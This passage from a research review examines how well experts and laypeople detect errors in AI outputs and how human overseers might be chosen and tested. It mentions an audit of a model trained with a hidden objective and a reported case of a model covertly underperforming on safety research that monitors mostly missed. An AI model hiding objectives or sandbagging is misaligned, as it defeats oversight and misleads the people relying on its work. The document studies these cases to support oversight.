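Somebody also has to do the checking, which takes time. In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who drafted documents with generative AI said that they verified 70% of the content on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more verified less. Some may have sensibly skimmed passages that rarely go wrong, while others may have become careless, and the survey can't distinguish the two. People use drafts to save time, so they are under pressure to skip the check. In one simulation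 described in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, warns that errors in drafted replies can slow doctors down.

Domain knowledge matters most when no quick check exists, as with the mammograms, and when someone has to decide what to check. The aircraft engineer knows that the maintenance rule uses the word "or", and the complexity theorist knows what a definition of running time must include. But reviewers can't rely on knowledge they only keep in their heads, because a fluent draft or a confident recommendation can lead them to overlook it.

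Experts may find more errors if they turn their knowledge into a list of specific questions. When Fox and colleagues asked an AI reviewer whether anything important was missing from a note, the reviewer's best design flagged 8% of the notes with omissions and 7% of the complete ones. They then had a model list the facts established in the consultation and check the note for each one. This procedure flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and only 3% of the complete ones, so it did better but still missed most of the incomplete notes. Nobody has shown that doctors would gain as much from working this way, and listing the facts of every consultation by hand would take much of the work of writing the note itself.

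## AI researchers and developers looking for errors in AI outputs

Builders know many of the ways a language model can go wrong, such as inventing a reference, presenting an old idea as new, or giving a reason for an answer that played no part in producing it. This should help them know where to look, and language-model researchers scored well at recognising machine-written text. But there seems to be no experiment comparing how many errors builders and laypeople find in the same outputs. The evidence comes instead from builders' professional work and from experiments on how readily they trust software and its explanations.

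### Invented references in machine-learning papers

Peer review at machine-learning conferences is a natural test, because most of the reviewers build or study models and many authors now write with chatbots. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted in 2025, after three to five expert reviewers had read each one. After the reviewers had finished, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, found that at least 53 of the accepted papers, about 1%, cited works that do not exist. Broader checks have since found more.

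Each of those 53 papers had three to five reviewers, so the false references remained after a total of 159 to 265 expert readings. Fortune (2026) quotes the NeurIPS board as saying that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, which are things a model makes up. The board added that working out what the findings imply would take much more effort.

Some of the false references were hard to notice. Fortune describes cases in which a model altered a real reference by guessing an author's first name from an initial, adding or dropping a co-author, or rewording the title. A reviewer who knew the real paper could easily miss such changes. Other references listed "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" as authors, which should have made any reader suspicious, even one without technical knowledge. The Decoder points out that incorrect citations existed before chatbots. GPTZero's Alex Cui told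 the site that AI had made them more frequent, but he gave no figures.

Conferences on language processing have had the same problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe checked every paper, including workshop papers, published at three of the field's main conferences in 2024 and 2025, and found about 300 with invented references. The organisers of ACL, one of the three, later issued a statement on rejecting such papers without review. It holds authors responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit. Most of the people who wrote these roughly 300 papers presumably research language technology themselves, and they had more time and more reason than any reviewer to check their references.

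These figures leave out every invented reference that a reviewer caught in time, so they do not show how good reviewers are at finding them. If each of four reviewers had a 25% chance of noticing a false reference, about 32% of the papers containing one would still get past all four. The figures also don't allow a comparison with laypeople, because none reviewed the same papers. A librarian or a first-year student with a search engine could probably have found most of the false references, since the check requires no knowledge of machine learning. Like the lawyers who filed invented cases, the reviewers could have looked up the citations, but knowing that models invent them was not enough to make everyone do so.

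### Machine-written position papers

NeurIPS relied on software to identify papers written by a model. The conference has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. For 2026, its chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. In a June statement, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4%) for breaking the rule. It requested evidence of substantial human work for another 123 (12.7%).

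The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a paper into passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. With passages of about 300 words, it flagged every passage in 28% of the submissions. The chairs worried that a few generated sentences could get a long passage flagged, so they based their decisions on passages of about 100 words. This reduced the share of papers with at least 90% of their passages flagged from 42.7% to 12.7%. As a check, they ran the detector with its standard settings on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged fewer than half of the passages in each.

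Nobody tested whether expert reviewers could recognise the papers, so the chairs' decision is not evidence that reviewers would have failed. A detector applies the same rule to every paper, which matters when a verdict leads to rejection. The exercise was also about whether AI wrote the papers, so a rejected paper may contain no errors. But the chairs were concerned about errors when they made their rule, and argued that authors who submit AI-written text without verifying it leave reviewers to verify it.

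### What an instruction to search changes

Experts may find more problems when told what to look for. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 natural language processing researchers to search for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by language models. Ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates research. Four were proposals from an earlier study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, and 36 were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using that study's code. For the new proposals, participants named a topic they knew well, received five proposals on it and chose three to examine.

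The participants scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a step-by-step match with a method in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit. Eighteen documents received a 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases, but could not reach the authors in the other six. At least 24% of the documents therefore contained serious plagiarism.

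One confirmed case was a proposal for measuring a language model's uncertainty about its answers. Its "resonance graph" did the same job as an existing paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of the method matched too. Expert reviewers in the earlier study had read this proposal without identifying the source. They were judging how novel and feasible the ideas were, and overall they rated the AI-written proposals as more novel than those by people.

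The comparison with ordinary review covers only a few documents. Two of the four proposals from the earlier study and three of the ten AI Scientist papers were confirmed cases. The other seven confirmed cases were among the 36 new proposals, which no one had reviewed before, so there is no way to know whether ordinary reviewers would have missed them.

Gupta and Pruthi also changed several things at once in their instructions. They told participants to doubt that a language model could produce novel research and to look for the original paper as proof. They told them the study's hypothesis, that the documents contained plagiarism, and asked them to concentrate on strong cases. They also listed which parts of a proposal to read and recommended a search tool. Reviewers can rate novelty from a general impression, without the search that naming a source requires.

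All this probably made the participants more suspicious as well as more thorough. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge the risk, and in four cases researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered a score by two points or more. The set contained no proposals written by people, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Researchers also borrow from one another, and a suspicious reader might have found close matches for some human proposals too. However, an accusation that names a source is easy to check, and suspicion alone cannot explain the 12 confirmed cases, although the researchers who confirmed them may have been inclined to see their own work in somebody else's.

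There was no lay group, but tests of software suggest that knowing the literature helped. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the content of existing papers as new proposals. When GPT-4o was later given a proposal and its source side by side, it detected the plagiarism 89% of the time. When it had to find the source with an academic search engine, its detection rate fell to 68.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 88.8% to 51.3%. Finding the right paper was the harder part, and a researcher who remembers the literature has an advantage in doing that.

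That advantage comes from knowing the subject rather than from understanding how a language model generates text. The participants had both kinds of knowledge because the documents were about their own field. An AI developer reading an AI-written proposal in organic chemistry would have no such memory.

### Data scientists and their tools

Builders often inspect a model with software made by other builders, and they can trust that software too much. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use interpretability tools, which chart how much each piece of information affects a model's predictions. The model, which was not generative, used American census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted four faults in the data and gave credit for any sign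 of confusion or suspicion about them.

| Planted fault | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| Ages of some high earners replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

The participants noticed the planted faults in 11 of 44 chances (25%). They did much better when a question pointed directly at a problem. Ten of the 11 participants saw the difficulty when asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work well today. Kaur and colleagues count this as one of six issues, of which the average participant identified about 2.5.

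The participants were nevertheless confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Several explained away odd results, including one who noticed that being 38 seemed to raise a person's income more than any other age and concluded that this "makes sense". Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important information appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but few said anything was suspicious, and they considered it about as ready for use. Across both groups, only 18% rated the model's readiness as low. Most participants could not correctly explain what the scores on the charts meant.

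The survey also contains some evidence that technical experience helps. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. However, Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the link between experience and lower confidence in the model was fairly weak (a correlation of −0.27). The survey also compared practitioners only with one another. Laypeople might have done worse than all of them, or someone who works with census data might have immediately noticed that too many high earners were 38.

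### Explanations in words and numbers

An experiment that did include people without an AI background measured their impressions of a system and not their ability to find its faults. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 American students taking an AI course with 83 people from a crowdsourcing site who knew nothing about AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them:

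- One gave a reason for each move in ordinary language.
- One only stated the move, for example "I will move right".
- One displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

The numbers were the robot's estimates of how much reward each possible move would bring, and the robot always chose the move with the highest estimate. The numbers did not show why it valued one move above another. The students found this robot harder to understand than the one that stated its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to diagnose a failure, even though most did not know what the numbers meant. People without an AI background also associated numbers with intelligence, some because they could not understand the numbers. Across all the qualities ranked, though, the students' odds of placing the number robot higher were about twice those of people without an AI background.

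Ehsan and colleagues call the students' faith in numbers unwarranted, which is a little harsh. All three robots used these numbers to choose their moves, so the display was a real but partial record of the decision. An engineer who learned which number belonged to which move could have made some use of it.

The results for the robot that gave reasons are more worrying, because a separate language program had written its explanations to sound like a person thinking aloud. The explanations were plausible, but the robot had not used them to choose its moves. The students still ranked this robot above both others on every quality, including intelligence. Friendliness was the only quality on which the people without an AI background clearly preferred it to the robot that stated its moves. A course in AI therefore gave the students no evident protection against a fluent explanation. However, nobody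 told the participants where the explanations came from or asked them to look for errors, so the experiment cannot show whether the students would have questioned the explanations if they had needed to.

### Technical understanding and self-assessment

Overseers also need to know when their checking has failed. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 Americans to solve 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test with GPT-4o's help. Participants had to consult the model at least once per problem. They averaged 13.0 correct answers but believed they had 16.5. In an earlier study, people who solved the same problems without AI averaged 9.5.

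GPT-4o alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people using it, so participants did not improve on its answers overall. They may have corrected some of its errors, but they must also have lost points elsewhere, for example by rejecting good answers.

At the end, participants rated their own technical understanding of AI. Those who gave higher ratings did not score significantly better or worse than others, so their understanding did not noticeably help them correct the model. They overestimated their scores by more, but the correlation was weak (0.21) and accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation.

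Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer by the same person, the right answer had the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Technical understanding made no significant difference to this either. A second experiment, with 452 people and a reward for accurate self-assessment, produced the same general pattern of better scores and overconfidence.

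These results provide little evidence about builders, because the questionnaire was designed for non-experts and someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may overrate their logic score for the same reason. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they used a language model in a science task nor how well they did. Testing people's knowledge, as Ehsan and colleagues did, would give a better measure. Researchers could repeat Fernandes and colleagues' experiment with people who train language models, who might know which logic problems the models tend to get wrong.

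### Expertise with access to the model

In the most impressive result for builders, some of them could examine much more than the model's outputs. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not discover the objective.

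Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with restricted access. But the explanation is plausible, because training data, like the patient's record in the diabetes example, can contain evidence missing from the output. The fourth team also consisted of researchers, so expertise without access was not enough for that team.

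Expertise may still have been necessary. A layperson could do little with billions of weights, and even a researcher needs special tools to learn anything from them. But training data consist largely of text that anyone can read, so an investigative journalist who is used to searching leaked documents might do well with them, especially with some help from an engineer. No such team took part, so the exercise cannot separate the effect of the researchers' expertise from that of their access. A larger experiment could do so by recruiting both model builders and skilled investigators from other fields, then giving some people in each group full access and the rest only the model's replies.

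People who work with a model every day also have more evidence of its errors than a reviewer who sees a single output. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its staff had noticed a model doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

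## Using experts as overseers

Expertise is only part of what an overseer needs to stop bad outputs. The fault must leave a perceptible sign, and the expert must be able to interpret it at the pace of the job. The expert then needs the authority and the means to act. The expert's skill must also remain useful after the developer replaces the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list, in which the overseer must have the relevant cues, detect them, interpret them correctly and be able to intervene, and a workable intervention must exist.

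Because every condition has to hold, small weaknesses can combine to let many faults through. Suppose 90% of faults leave a readable sign, the expert can read 90% of those signs, has enough time and attention in a working day for 90% of the ones they can read, and stops the output in 90% of those cases. The expert then stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the faulty outputs. If a new model cuts the share of signs the expert can read to 50%, the figure falls to about 36%.

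### Where the chain breaks

Reviewers can't detect some errors from the output alone, such as the invented reason for raising a diabetes dose. To catch these, a hospital has to give the reviewer the patient's record.

Experts can also overlook something obvious because they are looking for something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites an experiment in which fingerprint analysts missed a large picture of a gorilla, embedded in the material they were examining, more often than novices did. Spotting a gorilla is very different from spotting a wrong dosage, but the result is a reason to doubt that specialists will notice a kind of fault they weren't told to look for.

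An expert who notices a fault may still be unable to act on it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A radiologist, for example, can correct a single report but usually has no power to change a model that keeps making the same mistake.

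People who are good at detecting AI-generated text can lose that skill when the model changes. One of the five frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study correctly judged every article in one batch but later missed most of the articles written by o1-pro.

### Rare faults

Even a good reviewer's flags are mostly wrong when faults are rare. Take 1,000 outputs of which 20 are faulty, and a reviewer with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The reviewer catches 18 faults and misses two, but also flags 98 of the 980 sound outputs. Only 18 of the 116 flags, or about 16%, are right. In general:

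share of flags that are right = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Accuracy is a poor way to choose an overseer because it depends on the share of outputs that are faulty, as well as on the reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate. When 2% of outputs are faulty, someone who approves everything without reading it is right 98% of the time but catches no faults. By accuracy, that person would rank above a reviewer who judges 90% of outputs correctly.

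The same reviewer would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.8% for half the flags to be right. Few people in any of the experiments on expertise came close to that. If 20 in 1,000 articles were AI-generated, only about a third of flags would be right even at the five frequent users' error rates on their first batch.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. If a clerk can check each flag against a database in two minutes, all 116 take less than four hours and the 98 false alarms do little harm. The same reviewer would do great damage if each flag started a misconduct case against a student.

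People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which undergraduates sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. The students knew what share of each set was cancerous. They missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when that share was 10%, and a smaller percentage when it was higher. This reluctance to label cells cancerous suits someone who only wants as many right answers as possible, but not a clinic looking for cancer.

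### Majority votes and shared errors

A common remedy is to ask several people. If five reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.991

so the majority is right about 99% of the time. A cheaper arrangement sends only the flagged outputs to a second reviewer, who decides which flags to keep. The table gives the average results for the same 1,000 outputs.

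| Arrangement | Faults caught (of 20) | Sound outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Outputs read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 18.0 | 98.0 | 16% | 1,000 |
| Second reviewer checks the flags | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% | 1,116 |
| Majority of five | 19.8 | 8.4 | 70% | 5,000 |
| Majority of five, with one fault that nobody can see | 19.0 | 8.4 | 69% | 5,000 |

In the last row each reviewer still catches 18 faults on average, but all five miss the same fault, so adding reviewers would never bring the total above 19. If every reviewer missed the same two of the 20 faults and caught the rest, five reviewers together would catch 18, the same number as one reviewer alone.

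Real votes come closer to the ideal when people make different mistakes. The five frequent users relied on different clues, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. Reviewers who trained together, use the same checklist or trust the same software are likely to share more mistakes.

AI reviewers also miss some of the same errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of several AI systems on research papers with 100 planted errors, seven of which no system found. The systems had the most trouble with errors of omission. Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in AI reviewers of clinical notes and tried five kinds of remedy, including collecting more votes. None made the reviewers reliable on individual notes.

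Voting can even make detection worse. Because the students missed slightly more than half of the cancerous cells when these were rare, a majority vote of seven students missed more than a single student did. All seven were too cautious about calling a cell cancerous, and for the same reason, so their errors did not cancel out.

Epping and colleagues found a way around this in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prize money. A fifth of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. A third of the pictures people saw had known answers, and the platform gave feedback on those. Some participants answered yes or no, and others estimated the probability that a cell was cancerous. The researchers then corrected the estimates with this formula:

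ln(q / (1 − q)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the estimate, q is the corrected probability, and the pictures with known answers determine α and β. In one set of averaged estimates, about three quarters of the cells rated 29% to 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous. With α = 1 and β = 1.72, the correction raises an estimate of 35% to 75%, which moves such cells from "probably harmless" to "probably cancerous".

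When nine people voted yes or no, the group missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When nine people gave estimates and the researchers corrected both the individual answers and the group average, the group missed about 9% and wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-cancerous cells. The participants had noticed more than their yes-or-no answers conveyed. But the method needs similar items with known answers, and a correction fitted to one model's faults may not work for the next model.

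### Volume, time and attention

Reviewers seldom have time to read every output five times. Clinicians in one simulation needed 4.5 minutes per note, and at that rate reading 1,000 notes once takes 75 hours. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% of the 86 deployed systems in one survey relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

The amount of checking a system needs can be hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. One explanation is that the second system better indicated which answers were likely to be wrong. A buyer who compared only accuracy could choose the system that needs about a third more review.

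Reviewers under time pressure tend to approve what they are given. Gaube and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to stay attentive during long periods of passive monitoring, and they warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. An overseer who had to review 200 drafts a day would have a reason not to check them against patients' records.

But attention can lapse long before anyone is tired. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a "silent" defect, meaning one with no obvious sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because the numbers are small. If the effect is real, rest breaks will not prevent it,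 because a single correct result was enough to make people less vigilant.

Participants were also often very confident after missing a defect, and seeing the results of the previous round did not correct this. Those who found a defect tended to have spent longer on the task. Managers can therefore judge a review better by the time spent on it than by the reviewer's confidence, although a slow reviewer may only have been distracted.

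### Developers, domain experts and mixed panels

No experiment seems to have compared developers, domain experts and mixed panels on the same outputs, so the choice of overseers has to be based on which faults each group can see.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight by timescale. A domain expert, such as a radiologist, corrects individual reports as they arrive. A developer examines results from many cases over days or weeks, looks for a decline in performance and retrains the system if necessary. A compliance officer checks that both follow the rules. This division suits what the two kinds of expert know, because a radiologist can see that a report omits a fracture but may not realise that such omissions doubled after an update. Developers can count the omissions, but only if radiologists record them.

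Splitting the work can spread responsibility so thinly that no one acts. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers. Each overseer therefore needs a defined task and a named person to report to.

Mixed panels work best when their members miss different faults, but a majority vote is then the wrong way to decide. A panel of one aircraft engineer and four programmers would approve the faulty aircraft-maintenance program by four votes to one, because only the engineer would know the maintenance rule. It would be better to let any member stop an output by naming a specific fault, which someone then checks against the maintenance manual. This produces more false alarms than a majority vote, so it suits cases where objections are easy to check.

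### People and machine detectors

Software is now better than nearly all people at judging whether a person or a model made something. In Müller and Choong's listening game, a detector classified 94.5% of the clips correctly, compared with 68.7% for the listeners. Its advantage was smaller on synthesisers that work like language models, where it caught 83.7% of the fakes and people caught 65.9%. The detector was trained on both public and internal recordings, and such programs often do worse on output from systems that were not in their training data.

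Müller and Choong suggest sending people the clips that the detector is unsure about. They cite earlier research in which listeners and detectors made different mistakes, which such a partnership requires. Liu and colleagues provide similar evidence for pictures. Their program scored 89.5% on a set of pictures chosen because they had deceived people or made them hesitate. However, referring uncertain items to people helps only if people beat the program on those items, and neither study tested this.

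With text, an automated detector can also provide reasons for its verdict. Desai and colleagues found in November 2026 that general-purpose models had caught up with Pangram, the commercial detector that NeurIPS used on its position papers. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, which has no obvious reason to publicise that comparison.

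The models did less well when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose. The best model identified the source of the prose in only about 81% of these cases, partly because Desai and colleagues counted even very light editing as AI writing. The models also sometimes gave unsound reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text as proof that the text was older than language models. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy was 35.4% when it gave this reason and 80.3% overall.

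A bad reason in a model's explanation does not show that its verdict is wrong. If the model cites an old date, a human reviewer would know that anyone can type one, and might want to reverse the verdict. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its verdicts on the prose, so the date probably had not decided most of them. A reviewer can still use the explanation as a list of things to check.

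The machine's help is more likely to both help and harm when the task is finding errors, since some of the dermatologists who consulted CORA abandoned correct answers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that training overseers and showing them a system's confidence scores have both helped inconsistently.

Another danger is that people will check only the cases AI flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. In one version, reviewers examined only the payments AI flagged. In the other, they also did ordinary reviews, which could find errors in unflagged cases. The table shows how many jurisdictions reached the study's target.

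| Share of detectable errors that AI flags | Flagged cases only | Flagged cases and ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and concern benefit payments, not model-generated text or images, but the principle also applies to them. In the simulation, ordinary review improved the total more than perfecting the AI's flags did. Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs is also the only way to learn how many faults the AI misses.

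### Access and conflicts of interest

Developers can inspect a model in ways that outsiders cannot, and in the auditing exercise at Anthropic, only the teams with such access discovered the model's hidden objective. Developers may also know which training step probably caused a fault, and they can repair it.

The experts who built a model have the most to lose from finding a serious fault in it. The fault can delay a release, cost sales and embarrass colleagues. This pressure could conflict with the requirement that an overseer's intentions fit the role. Expertise does not remove the pressure, and it may make someone better at arguing that a fault is harmless.

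Even employees who speak up may lack the power to change anything. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing. If the report is right, the experts recognised the danger, but the company failed to act on their concerns.

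Anonymous reporting gives less protection than it once did. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 confidential reviews of machine-learning papers from 2020, and it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Identification depends on how much of a person's public writing the model has learned from, so researchers who publish a lot are the easiest to identify. An engineer who has published many papers could not count on staying anonymous after writing a critical memo.

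Outside auditors have less reason to protect a product, but a developer that pays its own auditor can decline to hire that auditor again. An auditor who sees only the model's replies may also be no better placed than the unsuccessful team at Anthropic. Oversight needs both independence and access. The developer's staff could, for example, operate the tools and explain the system while someone else chooses the tests, keeps the results and decides whether the model passes.

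### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also let them remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on judging AI output critically still did much worse when some of the advice was wrong.

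Article 14 mentions competence only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, though it is often treated as the source of the Act's competence requirement. For this use, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 1%. The real figure would be higher because two people looking at the same close resemblance will not make fully independent errors.

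Under the general duty in the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them support. A hospital that uses such a system therefore cannot meet the duty by citing the skill of the developer's engineers. Neither article sets a test or a minimum hit rate, and a job title might be the only evidence of competence an organisation keeps.

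These rules do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards they were preparing for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

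The US companies SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in December 2026 to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date.

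The dates implement a September accord that President Trump called "morally binding", but Duball notes that the government announced no way to enforce it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The December commitments also set no qualifications for the teams or the auditors, so a company could meet every date and still appoint people whose ability to find faults has never been measured.

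### How to qualify an overseer

An organisation can measure that ability directly by giving candidates outputs with known faults. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a good model for such a test. An AI reviewer checked a short financial brief on three companies, using company reports filed after the AI's training data were collected. The brief was either sound or contained one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period, a number from another company or a number with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything, so the test showed how much it checked as well as whether it succeeded. The results do not show how people would do, but an employer could give people the same task.

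The faults used to test overseers should come from the model they will supervise. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* warns that planted errors may differ from those that occur naturally, and a test full of swapped digits would reward proofreading. It would be better to check a sample of the current model's work completely and use the mistakes found there. The test should include omissions, which people and machines both miss, and should give candidates the records and software they would have at work.

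Results should include the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate, and the test needs enough items to estimate both reliably. A candidate who catches 18 of 20 planted faults could plausibly have a true hit rate between 68% and 99%, while catching 90 of 100 narrows that range to between 82% and 95%.

At a realistic fault rate of 2%, a test with 100 faults would need 5,000 outputs, too many for any candidate to review. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs is practical and gives a fair estimate of sensitivity. But it will probably overstate the hit rate in ordinary work, because people flag more readily when faults are common. The organisation can check how the same person behaves when faults are rare by occasionally planting a fault in ordinary work, provided that it removes the fault before anyone relies on the output.

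Telling overseers how they did on the planted faults may help them stay alert. In the DiagnosUs experiment, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms when half of the pictures with feedback showed cancerous cells, rather than a fifth. An organisation can adjust how readily its reviewers flag faults by changing the share of planted ones, but it should watch the rates of both misses and false alarms.

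The pass mark should depend on how serious a false alarm is in the job. For a panel, the organisation should also record the faults that all its members missed, since adding similar people will not find them.

Each time the model is updated, overseers need to be tested on new examples of that release's faults before it goes into full use. Thirty generated articles were enough to show that the frequent user had trouble with o1-pro.
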